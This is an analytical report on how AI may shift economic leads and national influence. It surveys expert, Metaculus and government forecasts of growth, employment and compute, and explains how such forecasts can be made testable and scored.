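On a broad index of tests, the best Chinese models trail American ones by about half a year. If economic growth were delayed by the same amount, the leader would have a 12% economic lead, which is valuable but far from dominance. A tenfold lead would require holding the follower back for a decade, for example by denying it chips or by using a brief military advantage. The economic delay could also be much longer than the gap between models, since a country short of computing power might have a good model but be unable to run enough copies of it.

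Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study, examines when a lead grows and when it fades. Its model tracks the gaps between two economies in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it and how much hardware they have. Better AI leads to wider deployment, from which developers learn how to improve the AI. Deployment also earns money, which buys more hardware. Working against this loop, technology leaks to the follower, and the leader cannot expand its capital instantly. A much simplified version is:

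gap next year = gap this year × (1 + widening rate − catch-up rate)

If the gap starts at 10 points, the feedback widens it by 15% a year and imitation narrows it by 20%, it shrinks to 6 points after ten years. With feedback of 25%, it grows to 16 points. Across thousands of simulations, Sytsma found both shrinking and growing gaps. Learning from users and reinvesting profits was sometimes enough to make a lead permanent, even if AI did not speed up its own development. The model assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it or misuses it, so it identifies the forces that matter but does not estimate how likely either outcome is.

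Early data would barely distinguish these two futures. After two years, the gap would be 9 points in one and 11 in the other, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. Yet Sytsma finds that a follower's countermeasures work best while the gap is small, so governments would have to act before they could learn much from the gap itself. Sytsma therefore recommends tracking the forces behind it, such as how fast deployment grows, how heavily each side invests in hardware and how much developers learn from use.

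Comparing countries that use AI with countries that build it would help to test the two views. If Ding is right, countries that use AI heavily should gain about as much productivity whether or not they build leading models. If the first-mover case is right, the country with the best models should get most of the gains, and its lead should keep growing. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore are poor test cases on their own because they are small and rich, and oil prices or world trade could outweigh any effect of AI. Researchers could instead compare industries that are more and less exposed to AI within each of several dozen countries, which would control for anything that affects a whole economy. There is little to compare so far. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in March 2026 that the effects of generative AI on American productivity had not really begun to appear.

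### Influence through dependence

A country can gain influence from AI without growing faster if others come to rely on what it supplies. Market shares measure how much a country uses from one supplier, but its dependence also rests on how long replacing that supplier would take. A government that gets 80% of its AI from a foreign cloud company but could switch in a month is less dependent than one that needs foreign chips for 30% of its computing and would take ten years to make its own.

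Most countries currently start with American platforms. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal describes a world with two AI powers, in which the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea try to reduce their dependence by becoming strong in one part of the industry, such as energy, chips or data centres. He doubts that they can control their whole AI supply chain. He points out that American companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation.

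Such influence would belong first to the companies, and the American government would have it only if it could direct them. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic's Claude model was supporting American military operations in Iran at the time. A count of countries that rely on American AI would therefore overstate the American government's influence whenever American companies disagreed with it. Segal thinks China's Communist Party has firmer control over its technology companies.

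China needs Nvidia's chips, but Nvidia also needs critical minerals whose supply China dominates. JPMorganChase judges that this has made Washington reluctant to retaliate against China. In an October 2025 truce, for example, Washington suspended for a year a rule extending its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and Beijing suspended its latest controls on rare earths. This is evidence of influence on both sides, because each gave up a policy it had wanted. However, the truce also covered tariffs, so nobody can say how much the minerals or the chips contributed on their own. China's leverage came from mining and refining, and AI increased it by raising demand for chips. AI can therefore add to the power of a country that does not lead in it.

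Open models, which anyone can download and run, are the main way Chinese AI spreads abroad. JPMorganChase reported in May 2026 that Chinese open models were gaining market share worldwide and that DeepSeek's V4 outperformed American open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, estimated that in the latest year of its data, Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and American developers for about 16%.

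Download counts are a rough measure of use. One company's servers may download the same model again every time they restart, while another company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it. The number of new models that developers build on top of Chinese ones would be harder to inflate by accident, and surveys of which models companies run would be better still.

Even an accurate count would not measure coercive power. A hospital in Kenya that runs a Chinese model on its own computers keeps the model whatever Beijing decides, whereas a hospital that rents an American model through the cloud could lose it overnight. The Chinese developer could stop publishing new versions, but that is a much weaker threat. JPMorganChase expects China's influence to come from other sources, such as technical standards, data and being the preferred supplier of infrastructure in much of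 the developing world. Those effects would be slow. One sign would be that countries whose developers had come to rely on Chinese models later adopted Chinese technical standards at a higher rate than similar countries whose developers had not.

The most direct evidence of influence would be a government changing its policy because a supplier threatened to withhold AI. Analysts could list such threats and calculate how often the target gave way. The success rate would be hard to interpret, because suppliers mainly make threats they expect to work, and because the most effective influence leaves no record. For example, the data would omit a government that never proposes a tax on American cloud companies because it fears losing access.

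Other pressures can produce the same concession. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies, most of them American, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. The threat was about tariffs, though a count of concessions to American technology might include this case. A convincing example would involve an explicit threat to cut off access to AI, followed soon by a policy change, with no larger trade or security dispute under way.

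## What have forecasters predicted in these figures?

Several groups have made forecasts about AI that include both a figure and a date, so readers can compare them with data. Most of these forecasts concern the American economy, a few concern science, and hardly any concern the power of countries. Many other predictions about AI include neither a figure nor a date.

### Growth and participation in three scenarios

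The fullest set of forecasts comes from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who have a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Participants saw past data for each figure before forecasting it, and took about eight hours on average to complete the survey. For the main figures, they gave a best guess, a low value that they thought the outcome had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high value that they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding.

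Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the organisation behind the survey, describes the 69 economists who took part as "leading", but only two came from the list of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. They were also younger and less cited than the economists invited. Karger and colleagues gave more weight to under-represented groups to correct for this, but the results changed little.

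Participants also estimated the probabilities of three scenarios for AI in 2030. The scenarios include only abilities that AI has as cheaply and reliably as people do, and they don't specify how widely people will use AI.

| Scenario for 2030 | Example of what AI can do | Economists' average probability | Median growth forecast, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% a year |
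| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days | 47.4% | 2.6% a year |
| Rapid | Most mental and physical tasks, better than people | 14.0% | 3.3% a year |

Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6% and the public gave it 18.1%. The growth figures are conditional forecasts, meaning forecasts of one thing on the assumption that another happens. Weighting them by the probabilities gives:

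0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 = 2.5

The weighted figure matches the economists' overall median of 2.5% a year, which is barely above the 2.4% of the past five years. If they had thought the rapid scenario twice as likely, the weighted figure would have risen only to 2.6%. The table compares their overall forecasts with those that assume rapid progress.

| Economists' median forecast | Latest value in the survey | 2030 | 2030, rapid | 2050 | 2050, rapid |
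|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, yearly | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Total factor productivity growth, yearly | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Labour's share of output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

The 2030 growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029, so it ends before AI has to reach the level that the rapid scenario describes for the end of 2030. That could explain why 3.3% seems low, but not why the forecast for 2050 is only slightly higher. People who work on AI expected faster growth, with a median of 5.3% for 2050 in the rapid scenario.

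Labour force participation in the United States will probably fall even without AI because the population is ageing. To isolate AI's effect, Karger and colleagues compared the 2050 forecasts for rapid progress (55.0%) and slow progress (59.2%). The 4.2-point difference is about 11 million of 270 million adults, which they round down to 10 million "lost jobs". Some of those people might stop working because they could afford to, so the figure doesn't measure how many workers AI would push out. The economists were also very unsure, and their median low and high values for participation in 2050 under rapid progress were 45.5% and 61%.

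### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about its effects?

In 2025, the economist Tom Cunningham argued that people who disagree about AI's economic impact mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. The table illustrates both kinds of disagreement with three invented economists.

| Invented economist | Chance of rapid progress | Growth without it | Growth with it | Overall forecast |
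|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2.4% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| B | 30% | 2.4% | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| C | 10% | 2.4% | 6.4% | 2.8% |

A and B disagree only about AI progress, while A and C disagree only about its effects. To see which kind of disagreement was more common, Karger and colleagues combined the real economists' forecasts and divided their variance, a measure of spread, into four parts.

| Source of the spread | Growth, 2025–2029 | Participation, 2050 |
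|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Economists disagree far more about AI's effects than about AI progress, though most of the spread in their forecasts of those effects comes from individual economists being unsure. In written comments, they mostly cited slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population as reasons to expect modest growth.

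The method understates disagreement about AI progress. It merges the slow and moderate scenarios, because participants gave low and high values only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast. Two economists who differ only on whether progress will be slow or moderate therefore appear to disagree about effects. A rough calculation from the spread of participants' probabilities and the 0.6-point difference in growth between the two scenarios suggests that the merging accounts for about a seventh of the apparent disagreement about effects in the growth forecasts, which is too little to overturn the conclusion.

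Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have pictured different kinds of AI under the same label, so one person's "rapid" scenario could barely meet the description while another's far exceeded it. Another expert panel gives their conclusion some support, because in February 2026 it gave the rapid scenario a higher probability but made similar economic forecasts. Neither group necessarily represents the people at AI companies who expect the fastest progress, so Cunningham could still be right about the disagreement between those people and economists.

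### Forecasts from Acemoglu and Amodei

Daron Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on total factor productivity, at most about 0.07 percentage points a year, is among the lowest. He published it in 2024 and reached it by multiplying two numbers:

productivity gain = share of tasks AI can profitably do × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu put the share at 4.6% of the economy and the saving at 14.4%, which gives a total gain of 0.66% over ten years. The share is small because he assumed that businesses would find it worthwhile to use AI for only about a quarter of the tasks exposed to it. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also used estimates of which tasks are exposed, but they made different assumptions about adoption and profitability and reached 0.5 to 1.3 points a year. The estimates therefore differ largely because of assumptions about how widely businesses will find AI worth using.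 Acemoglu's calculation also counts only savings on existing tasks, so it would miss any growth from discoveries that AI makes possible.

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected 5% unemployment in 2030, or 6% if AI progress was rapid. Even the AI specialists' median forecast for 2050 under rapid progress was 8%.

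Amodei said what AI "could" do and gave no probability, so he may have been describing a risk rather than the outcome he thought most likely. His unemployment range can be compared with the rate the government publishes every month. Official statistics don't count entry-level white-collar jobs as a group, so someone would have to define that group before anyone could measure whether half of those jobs had gone.

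### Metaculus on jobs and graduates

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026) collects forecasts about American work from anyone who registers and updates them continuously. Forecasters enter a probability distribution for each figure, and Metaculus publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Five of its professional forecasters also take part and must explain their reasoning. The accompanying *Labor Automation Tournament* offers $35,000 in prizes, some of which reward comments.

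| Median forecast for 2035 | On 5 June 2026 | On 18 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total employment, change since 2025 | −2.0% | −3.3% |
| Financial specialists | −2.8% | −12.9% |
| Software developers | −8.1% | −11.0% |
| Lawyers and law clerks | −9.0% | −10.3% |
| Restaurant servers | +8.2% | −6.2% |
| Registered nurses | +10.6% | +13.3% |
| Unemployment rate of new graduates | 11.6% | 11.8% |

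Only a few dozen people forecast each figure, and some medians changed a lot in four months. The forecast for restaurant servers fell by 14 points, though the job changed little over the summer. The forecast for graduate unemployment is steadier, at 7.9% for 2027 and 10.3% for 2030, compared with about 6% now.

In its first round of results, Metaculus reported that employment in the "most AI-exposed" occupations would shrink by 17.2% by 2035, while the least exposed would grow by 4.6%. But Metaculus forms these groups from the three occupations with the worst forecasts and the three with the best, not from exposure scores. Applying the same rule to the October medians gives a fall of 11.4% and a rise of 7.1%. Choosing the extremes also makes the gap look wider than it is, because some forecasts will be unusually high or low by chance.

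By contrast, the official projection in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, is that employment will grow 3.5% between 2025 and 2035. The Bureau's *Employment Projections* (2025) projected 3.1% growth from 2024 to 2034, which news reports and Metaculus often round to 3%. If Metaculus and the Bureau counted jobs the same way, their forecasts for 2035 would differ by almost 12 million jobs.

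The Bureau's method could hardly project a large fall in jobs, because it assumes full employment in the final year, which makes the number of jobs roughly follow the size of the workforce. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the method would project more output and the same number of jobs. The Bureau calls the result a scenario, not a forecast, and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than in the past.

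In its official projection, the Bureau already expects AI and other automation to help remove 752,100 office and administrative jobs, so Metaculus isn't quite right to treat that projection as a rough picture of a world with little or no AI. Metaculus's question about employment if AI stops improving provides a better comparison.

| Source | Employment in 2035, compared with 2025 |
|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | +3.5% |
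| Metaculus, if AI stops improving | −0.8% |
| Metaculus, if the economy grows | −3.1% |
| Metaculus, overall | −3.3% |

Further AI progress accounts for about 2.5 points of the fall that Metaculus forecasters expect, or roughly four million jobs. Fear of recession accounts for little of it. The remaining 4.3-point gap with the Bureau could reflect AI that firms already have, or the forecasters may be more pessimistic than the Bureau. These are rough estimates, since 40 people answered the question about AI and 53 answered the main one.

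Metaculus forecasts imply a one-in-four chance that employment will fall by 12.8% or more, and the same chance that it will grow by at least 3.5%, the Bureau's figure. One professional forecaster, Ľuboš Saloky, expects a fall of about 11%. Another, Patrick Molgaard, thinks displacement could be slow and points out that employment of photographic process workers took five years to halve after technology made most of their work obsolete.

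Metaculus forecasters also expect output per hour to rise by 15.3% between 2025 and 2030, or about 2.9% a year. The economists' median forecast for 2030 was 2.0% a year. Productivity growth as fast as Metaculus forecasters expect, combined with falling employment, would point to displacement, and the economists mostly don't expect that combination.

### Papers, drugs and theorems

For science, the most useful forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute questions every month. Its 339 experts come from industry, universities and policy organisations (Tetlock and Karger, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Even forecasts of adoption depend heavily on who makes them. The panel's median forecast is that AI will assist 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the economists in the institute's other survey said 10%.

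According to the news site Aigazine, the panel's median forecast is that 30% of papers in physics, materials science and medicine will involve AI by 2030, up from 3%. LEAP tied the question to a repeat of one study because another way of detecting AI in papers could give a very different share. The forecast does not cover whether the papers will be better.

Two other questions concern results more directly. The median expert gives a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one when the panel answered. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of experts put the chance at 81% and the most pessimistic quarter at 30%. The second question is about medicine. The optimists expect AI-discovered drugs to make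 up 50% of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, and the pessimists expect 10%.

The mathematics forecast may already be out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Problems. If mathematicians accept it, an event that experts gave a 20% chance of happening by 2030, according to Aigazine, will have happened within a year of the forecast. The wording of the question also matters. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its median date is December 2035, from only 17 forecasters.

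OpenAI has a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it repeated in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). This is weaker evidence than a forecast because OpenAI can put more money into reaching the target and strongly influences what people will count as an automated researcher. Ambitious dates also help a company attract investors and staff.

### Compute and power

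Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's future in AI, contains one of the few forecasts of national compute. It estimates that the world's AI computing capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. The United States would have a little under 70% of it, China 15%, Europe 5% and all other countries 11%.

Europe 2031 estimated Europe's share from a list of existing and announced data centres, some of which may never be built, and China's from other forecasters' unpublished work. The American share is what remains after subtracting the other three, so any error in them changes it too. If China's share and the rest of the world's were each five points higher than expected, the American share would fall below 60% even if American plans did not change.

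China's rise from 11% to 15% also depends on measuring compute by electrical power, which favours its less efficient chips. If Chinese chips remain as far behind as they are now, 15% of the world's gigawatts would be only about 7% of the world's computing performance. Europe 2031 describes a more ambitious European policy that would raise Europe's share to 15%, with most of the gain coming from America's share. That figure is a goal, and Europe 2031 doesn't estimate how likely Europe is to reach it.

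Compute is only an input to power, and there are few forecasts of power itself. Karger and colleagues asked only about the American economy, so their growth forecasts can't be compared with any for China under the same scenarios. The Situational Awareness essays forecast one country's economic dominance but give no probability or threshold. One of Metaculus's example questions is about a war between the United States and China before 2035, but a war wouldn't by itself show that AI had changed the balance of power.

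The table compares the main forecasts with the latest values. Some of the values are based on slightly different definitions from the forecasts, particularly those for graduates and the American share of compute.

| Figure | Latest value | Forecast | Date of forecast | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US GDP growth | 2.4% a year, 2021–2025 | 2.5% a year for 2025–2029 (3.3% if AI progress is rapid) | October 2025 to February 2026 | Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues |
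| US labour force participation | 62% | 58.3% in 2050 (55.0% if rapid) | October 2025 to February 2026 | Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues |
| AI's addition to US productivity growth | None clearly visible | About 0.07 points a year over ten years | 2024 | Acemoglu |
| US unemployment | 4.1%, October 2026 | 5% in 2030 (6% if rapid) | October 2025 to February 2026 | Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues |
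| US unemployment | 4.1%, October 2026 | Could reach 10–20% by 2030 | May 2025 | Amodei |
| US employment | 170.3 million jobs, 2025 | +3.5% by 2035 | August 2026 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| US employment | 170.3 million jobs, 2025 | −3.3% by 2035 | October 2026 | Metaculus |
| Unemployment of new US graduates | About 6% | 10.3% in 2030, 11.8% in 2035 | October 2026 | Metaculus |
| Papers involving AI in three sciences | 3%, 2025 | 30% in 2030 | 2025 | LEAP |
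| Millennium Prize Problem solved with AI's help | One claimed solution, September 2026 | 60% chance by 2040 | 2025 | LEAP |
| Automated AI researcher | Not yet announced | March 2028 (a target) | Repeated September 2026 | OpenAI |
| US share of AI compute | 72% of compute added since 2022 | Just under 70% in 2031 | 2026 | Europe 2031 |
| China's share of AI compute, by electrical power | About 11% | About 15% in 2031 | 2026 | Europe 2031 |

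## How can such forecasts be tested?

Many claims about AI cannot be shown wrong, because nobody has said what would count against them. "AI will transform entry-level work" would fit a collapse in graduate hiring, a rise in graduates' pay, or a year in which juniors kept their jobs but did different tasks. Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress published in April 2025. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give people specific hypotheses to check, even if any one of them is unlikely.

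### Turning a claim into a question

Forecasters make a claim testable by writing resolution criteria, which specify how a question will be settled, by which source and on what date. For entry-level work, one possible measure is the payroll gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report.

| Part of the question | Possible choice | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Employment gap between more and less exposed occupations at ages 22 to 25, as a simple ratio | Switching to the firm-adjusted version, which gives smaller figures |
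| Source | The Stanford lab's ADP payroll figures | Picking whichever survey suits one side |
| Date | June 2028, as first published | Reopening the question after each revision |
| Threshold | 28% or more | Arguing over what "transform" means |
| Measurement breaks | Apply the June 2026 method, or cancel the question | Counting a new method as a change in the world |

The threshold comes from the recent trend. The gap grew from 15% to 19% in the eleven months to June 2026, and at that pace it would reach about 28% two years later. The question is therefore whether the gap will keep widening at least as fast as it has.

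The most important rule in a forecast question covers what happens if its data source changes or disappears. Question writers often let a judge use "another reliable source" if the first one disappears. But the American Community Survey shows a much smaller gap than the payroll data, so switching sources could change the answer from yes to no. arXiv's cap on submissions and the Census Bureau's new wording would have caused similar problems for any question that named a data series without saying how to handle changes to it.

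A yes would show that people who expected the gap to widen were right, but not that AI widened it.

Forecasts from AI companies need the same treatment. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research defined Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" precisely enough to turn out true or false, and put its chance of coming true at about 6%. Redwood gave Anthropic some credit for making a forecast, but wished the company had also made predictions for the period before the deadline. Without those, outsiders learn very little about the forecast's accuracy until the date arrives.

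### A real question about software developers

In Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as software developers*, forecasters estimate how the number of American developers will change from its 2025 level. Their median forecast for 2035 is a fall of 11%, but they see a one-in-four chance of a fall of 31% or more and the same chance of a rise of at least 6%.

The question is better than most because Metaculus names its source, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics. If the Bureau reclassifies jobs, a conversion table maps the new categories back to those of 2025. The answer could still mislead in several ways.

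First, the source leaves out self-employed people. If firms replace employees with freelancers, the count will fall even if the same people write the same software. Forecasters on the site list self-employment among their reasons to expect a lower figure. The count also misses people in other jobs who now write programs with AI's help.

Mapping occupations back to their old categories can distort measured changes in employment. After the last reclassification, the Bureau of Labor Statistics combined some occupations and divided others by ratios based on past employment, according to its *Methods of Projections Evaluation*. Suppose a new category of "AI systems staff" starts with 60,000 former developers and 40,000 other workers. Firms then cut the developers to 20,000 and keep everybody else. The old ratio assigns 60% of the remaining 60,000 people to developers, or 36,000, so a 67% fall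 would appear as a 40% fall.

The yearly figures may also be slow to show the full extent of a sudden fall, because each draws on about three years of survey responses. Metaculus notes that the Bureau advises caution in using these data to study trends.

The answer is also a number of people, so population growth would raise it. Metaculus tells forecasters to assume that the global population stays broadly stable, but the final count will depend on the actual population.

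The question doesn't mention AI, so it would resolve the same way whether a recession or AI cost 15% of developers their jobs. Metaculus' *Will the US employment-population ratio fall below the COVID-19 low* makes this explicit by adding "due to AI or otherwise" to its title. Such questions can be resolved without judging the cause, but a yes doesn't show whether AI was responsible. Forecasters gave the ratio a 15% chance of falling below that low for 2030.

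Leaving the cause to a judge creates a different problem, because forecasters then have to predict the judge's decision as well as the labour market. *How many of these jobs will have a 15% or more drop*, for example, allows for job categories that AI changes so much that statisticians rename or split them. It would probably count such a job as having lost employment, unless that would be "silly".

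Some questions rely on a statistic with a flaw that no rule can fix. For example, the median forecast for the average working week in 2035 is 36.5 hours. Metaculus forecasters warn of "dark leisure", in which people finish early with AI's help but stay at their desks doing something else. Reported hours could then hold steady while actual work fell.

### Scoring probabilities

Once a question has an answer, the simplest way to mark a probability is the Brier score, which counts a yes as 1 and a no as 0:

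Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose two forecasters consider whether the payroll gap will reach 28%.

| Stated probability | Score if it does not happen | Score if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The forecaster who said 10% scores better by 0.15 if the event doesn't happen and worse by 0.45 if it does. Over many such questions, the two forecasters would score equally well if the event happened a quarter of the time.

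The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by stating their true beliefs. Someone who believes that an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by saying 10% and 0.30 by saying 0%. A rule that used the plain difference between forecast and outcome, instead of its square, would reward false certainty, because the same person could expect 0.42 for saying 30% and 0.30 for saying 0%.

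One outcome is weak evidence about who forecasts better. If an event has a 10% chance, a forecaster who said 40% will still beat one who said 10% one time in ten. Over 20 unrelated questions like this, the first forecaster would come out ahead only about 1% of the time. But labour questions are rarely unrelated, since one recession would cut the number of designers, lawyers and sales staff together.

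Easy questions also produce high scores that reflect little skill. When the employment-ratio question resolved for 2023, the Metaculus community scored 99.1 out of a maximum of 100. Metaculus uses a logarithmic rule, which is also proper, and the score corresponds to about 99.4% confidence that employment would not collapse that year, which hardly anybody expected it to do. But the same forecast earned 1.2 points on a second scale, which compares forecasters with one another.

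The counterpart of the Brier score for numerical forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score. It treats a range as a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the change in employment will be below −20%, below −19% and so on, and adds up the Brier scores for each. If a forecaster gives a single number without a range, the score is the size of the error, so a forecast of −10% scores 5 points when the answer is −5%.

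Any of these scores needs an opponent, and the usual one is a simple trend:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's error / trend forecast's error)

Suppose an occupation grew by 10% in the past decade, so the trend forecast is another 10%. A forecaster predicts that it will shrink by 10%, and it shrinks by 2%. The trend forecast missed by 12 points and the forecaster by 8, which gives a skill of 0.33. The forecaster was right about the direction but greatly overestimated the decline. If the occupation had instead grown by 4%, the errors would have been 6 and 14 points and the skill −1.33, so the trend forecast would have been more accurate.

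### How far should one reading move belief?

Forecasts for 2030 or 2050 take years to resolve, but new figures arrive every month, and readers can use them to revise the odds. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid AI progress by 2030 an average probability of 14%. The revision has two steps:

likelihood ratio = chance of the reading under rapid progress / chance of the reading otherwise

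new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 14% probability of rapid progress means odds of 0.14 / 0.86, or 0.163. A reading three times as likely under rapid progress as without it raises the odds to 0.488, for a new probability of 0.488 / 1.488, or about 33%. The probability has more than doubled, but the odds are still about two to one against rapid progress.

| How much likelier the reading is under rapid progress | Probability rises from 14% to |
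|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 20% |
| 3 times | 33% |
| 10 times | 62% |

The "three times" is hard to justify. Economists' median forecast for annual GDP growth from 2025 to 2029 was 3.3% under rapid progress, and their forecasts for the other two scenarios average about 2.3%. If actual growth has a standard deviation of about one percentage point around either figure, a reading of exactly 3.3% would be only 1.6 times as likely under rapid progress as under the other scenarios. That would raise the probability of rapid progress from 14% to about 21%. Growth would have to average almost 4% a year for the reading to be three times as likely, and that average would not be known until the five years were over.

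A forecast should also change when evidence fails to appear. If a reading has a 60% chance of appearing under rapid progress and a 20% chance otherwise, its absence should lower the probability of rapid progress from 14% to about 8%.

Two readings rarely provide twice as much evidence as one. Applying the threefold ratio twice, once for payrolls and once for job adverts, would bring the probability to 59%. That is correct only if the two figures are independent within each scenario. They usually are not, because both fall whenever firms stop hiring, for any reason.

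### Two worlds and missing conditions

An average can describe an outcome that the forecaster thinks will not happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 14% chance that employment falls by 20% and an 86% chance that it grows by 3%. The average is a fall of 0.2%, or roughly no change. The median is growth of 3%, which does not reflect the possible 20% fall.

The continuous ranked probability score rewards keeping both worlds in the forecast.

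| Invented forecast | Score if employment grows by 3% | Score if it falls by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 14% chance of −20%, 86% chance of +3% | 0.5 | 17.0 |
| Single figure of −0.2% | 3.2 | 19.8 |

Lower is again better, so the full forecast does better in both cases. Survey organisers should therefore publish whole distributions. This problem affects the economists' growth forecasts less, because their growth figures for the different scenarios are so close that the scenarios overlap.

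Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never occurs. If the economists are right about the odds, there is an 86% chance that their forecasts for rapid progress will never be tested. Karger and colleagues reduced this problem by also asking for best guesses under slow and moderate progress, so one of the three forecasts should apply in 2030.

Someone still has to decide which scenario fits best. Each one combines research, programming, creative work and robotics, and participants had to choose the one that fitted best on balance. AI that outperforms every freelance programmer but cannot unload a dishwasher would fit two of them. The organisers could settle this by naming a panel of judges, or a set of tests, before 2030.

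Metaculus forecasts for 2030 have American employment falling by 0.7% with no condition, by 0.5% if AI benchmark results stagnate, and by 1.4% if real GDP grows. The larger fall under GDP growth more likely reflects a difference in who answered (29 people forecast that version and 38 the unconditional one) than a belief that growth would reduce employment. Differences of a percentage point between such questions are therefore poor evidence of AI's effect.

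A condition can also bring other changes with it. If AI stopped improving, investment in data centres would probably fall, and that could cost jobs by itself. Employment in that world would not show the effect of weaker AI alone.

Shorter-term forecasts can be tested sooner, but they may not separate the views that matter. For example, if the number of software developers declined steadily to −11% by 2035, it would be down about 2% by 2027. Forecasters' middle range for 2027 runs from a fall of 5.4% to a rise of 2.7%, so they would consider a 2% fall fairly ordinary.

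Asking about many occupations allows a better test because forecasters can predict which will do worse than others. A recession that hits everyone then matters less. Adding countries also helps separate the effects of AI from those of recessions, because new AI models reach many countries at about the same time, while their recessions don't all coincide.

Scoring forecasts of AI's capabilities separately from forecasts of its effects shows a forecaster what to correct. For example, a forecaster might have predicted in 2025 that AI would handle most five-day programming tasks by 2028 and that employment of developers would then fall by a fifth. If AI can do those tasks by 2028 but employment does not fall, the capability forecast scores well and the employment forecast scores badly, so the forecaster should rethink how firms use AI. A score for the employment forecast alone would not show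 which assumption was wrong.

### Frey and Osborne's 47%

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), the best-known forecast in this field, estimated that about 47% of American employment was at risk from computerisation. It gave no criteria for judging whether the forecast had come true.

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, reconstructed the method. Machine learning experts at an Oxford workshop helped label 70 occupations as fully automatable or not, and 37 were labelled automatable. A statistical model then estimated how those labels related to nine job characteristics, such as originality and manual dexterity, and used the results to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable. Occupations with a probability of 0.7 or more counted as high risk.

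Coelli and Borland doubt the experts' labels of which jobs can be automated. The experts marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the official task list for those jobs includes interviewing staff and interpreting how an organisation is doing. The experts also had to assume that the necessary data were available, but gathering information is a large part of many skilled jobs.

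Frey and Osborne wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs firms would actually automate. They gave the time frame as "some unspecified number of years", though elsewhere they expected high-risk occupations to face substitution "relatively soon". Their 47% figure was not a forecast of lost jobs, although readers took it as one, and because they gave no date, no employment figure could have proved it wrong.

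Researchers can still check whether occupations with higher scores have done worse. *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes new technology, found that they had, but only slightly. The correlation from 2013 to 2021 was 0.26, so the scores account for about 7% of the variation. Employment grew by 16.4% among insurance underwriters, whom ITIF describes as the occupation at highest risk, and fell by 8.9% among recreational therapists, the safest.

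Coelli and Borland ran a harder test, asking whether the scores improved on an older method that sorts jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are manual. For employment from 2013 to 2018, the scores added nothing to the older method.

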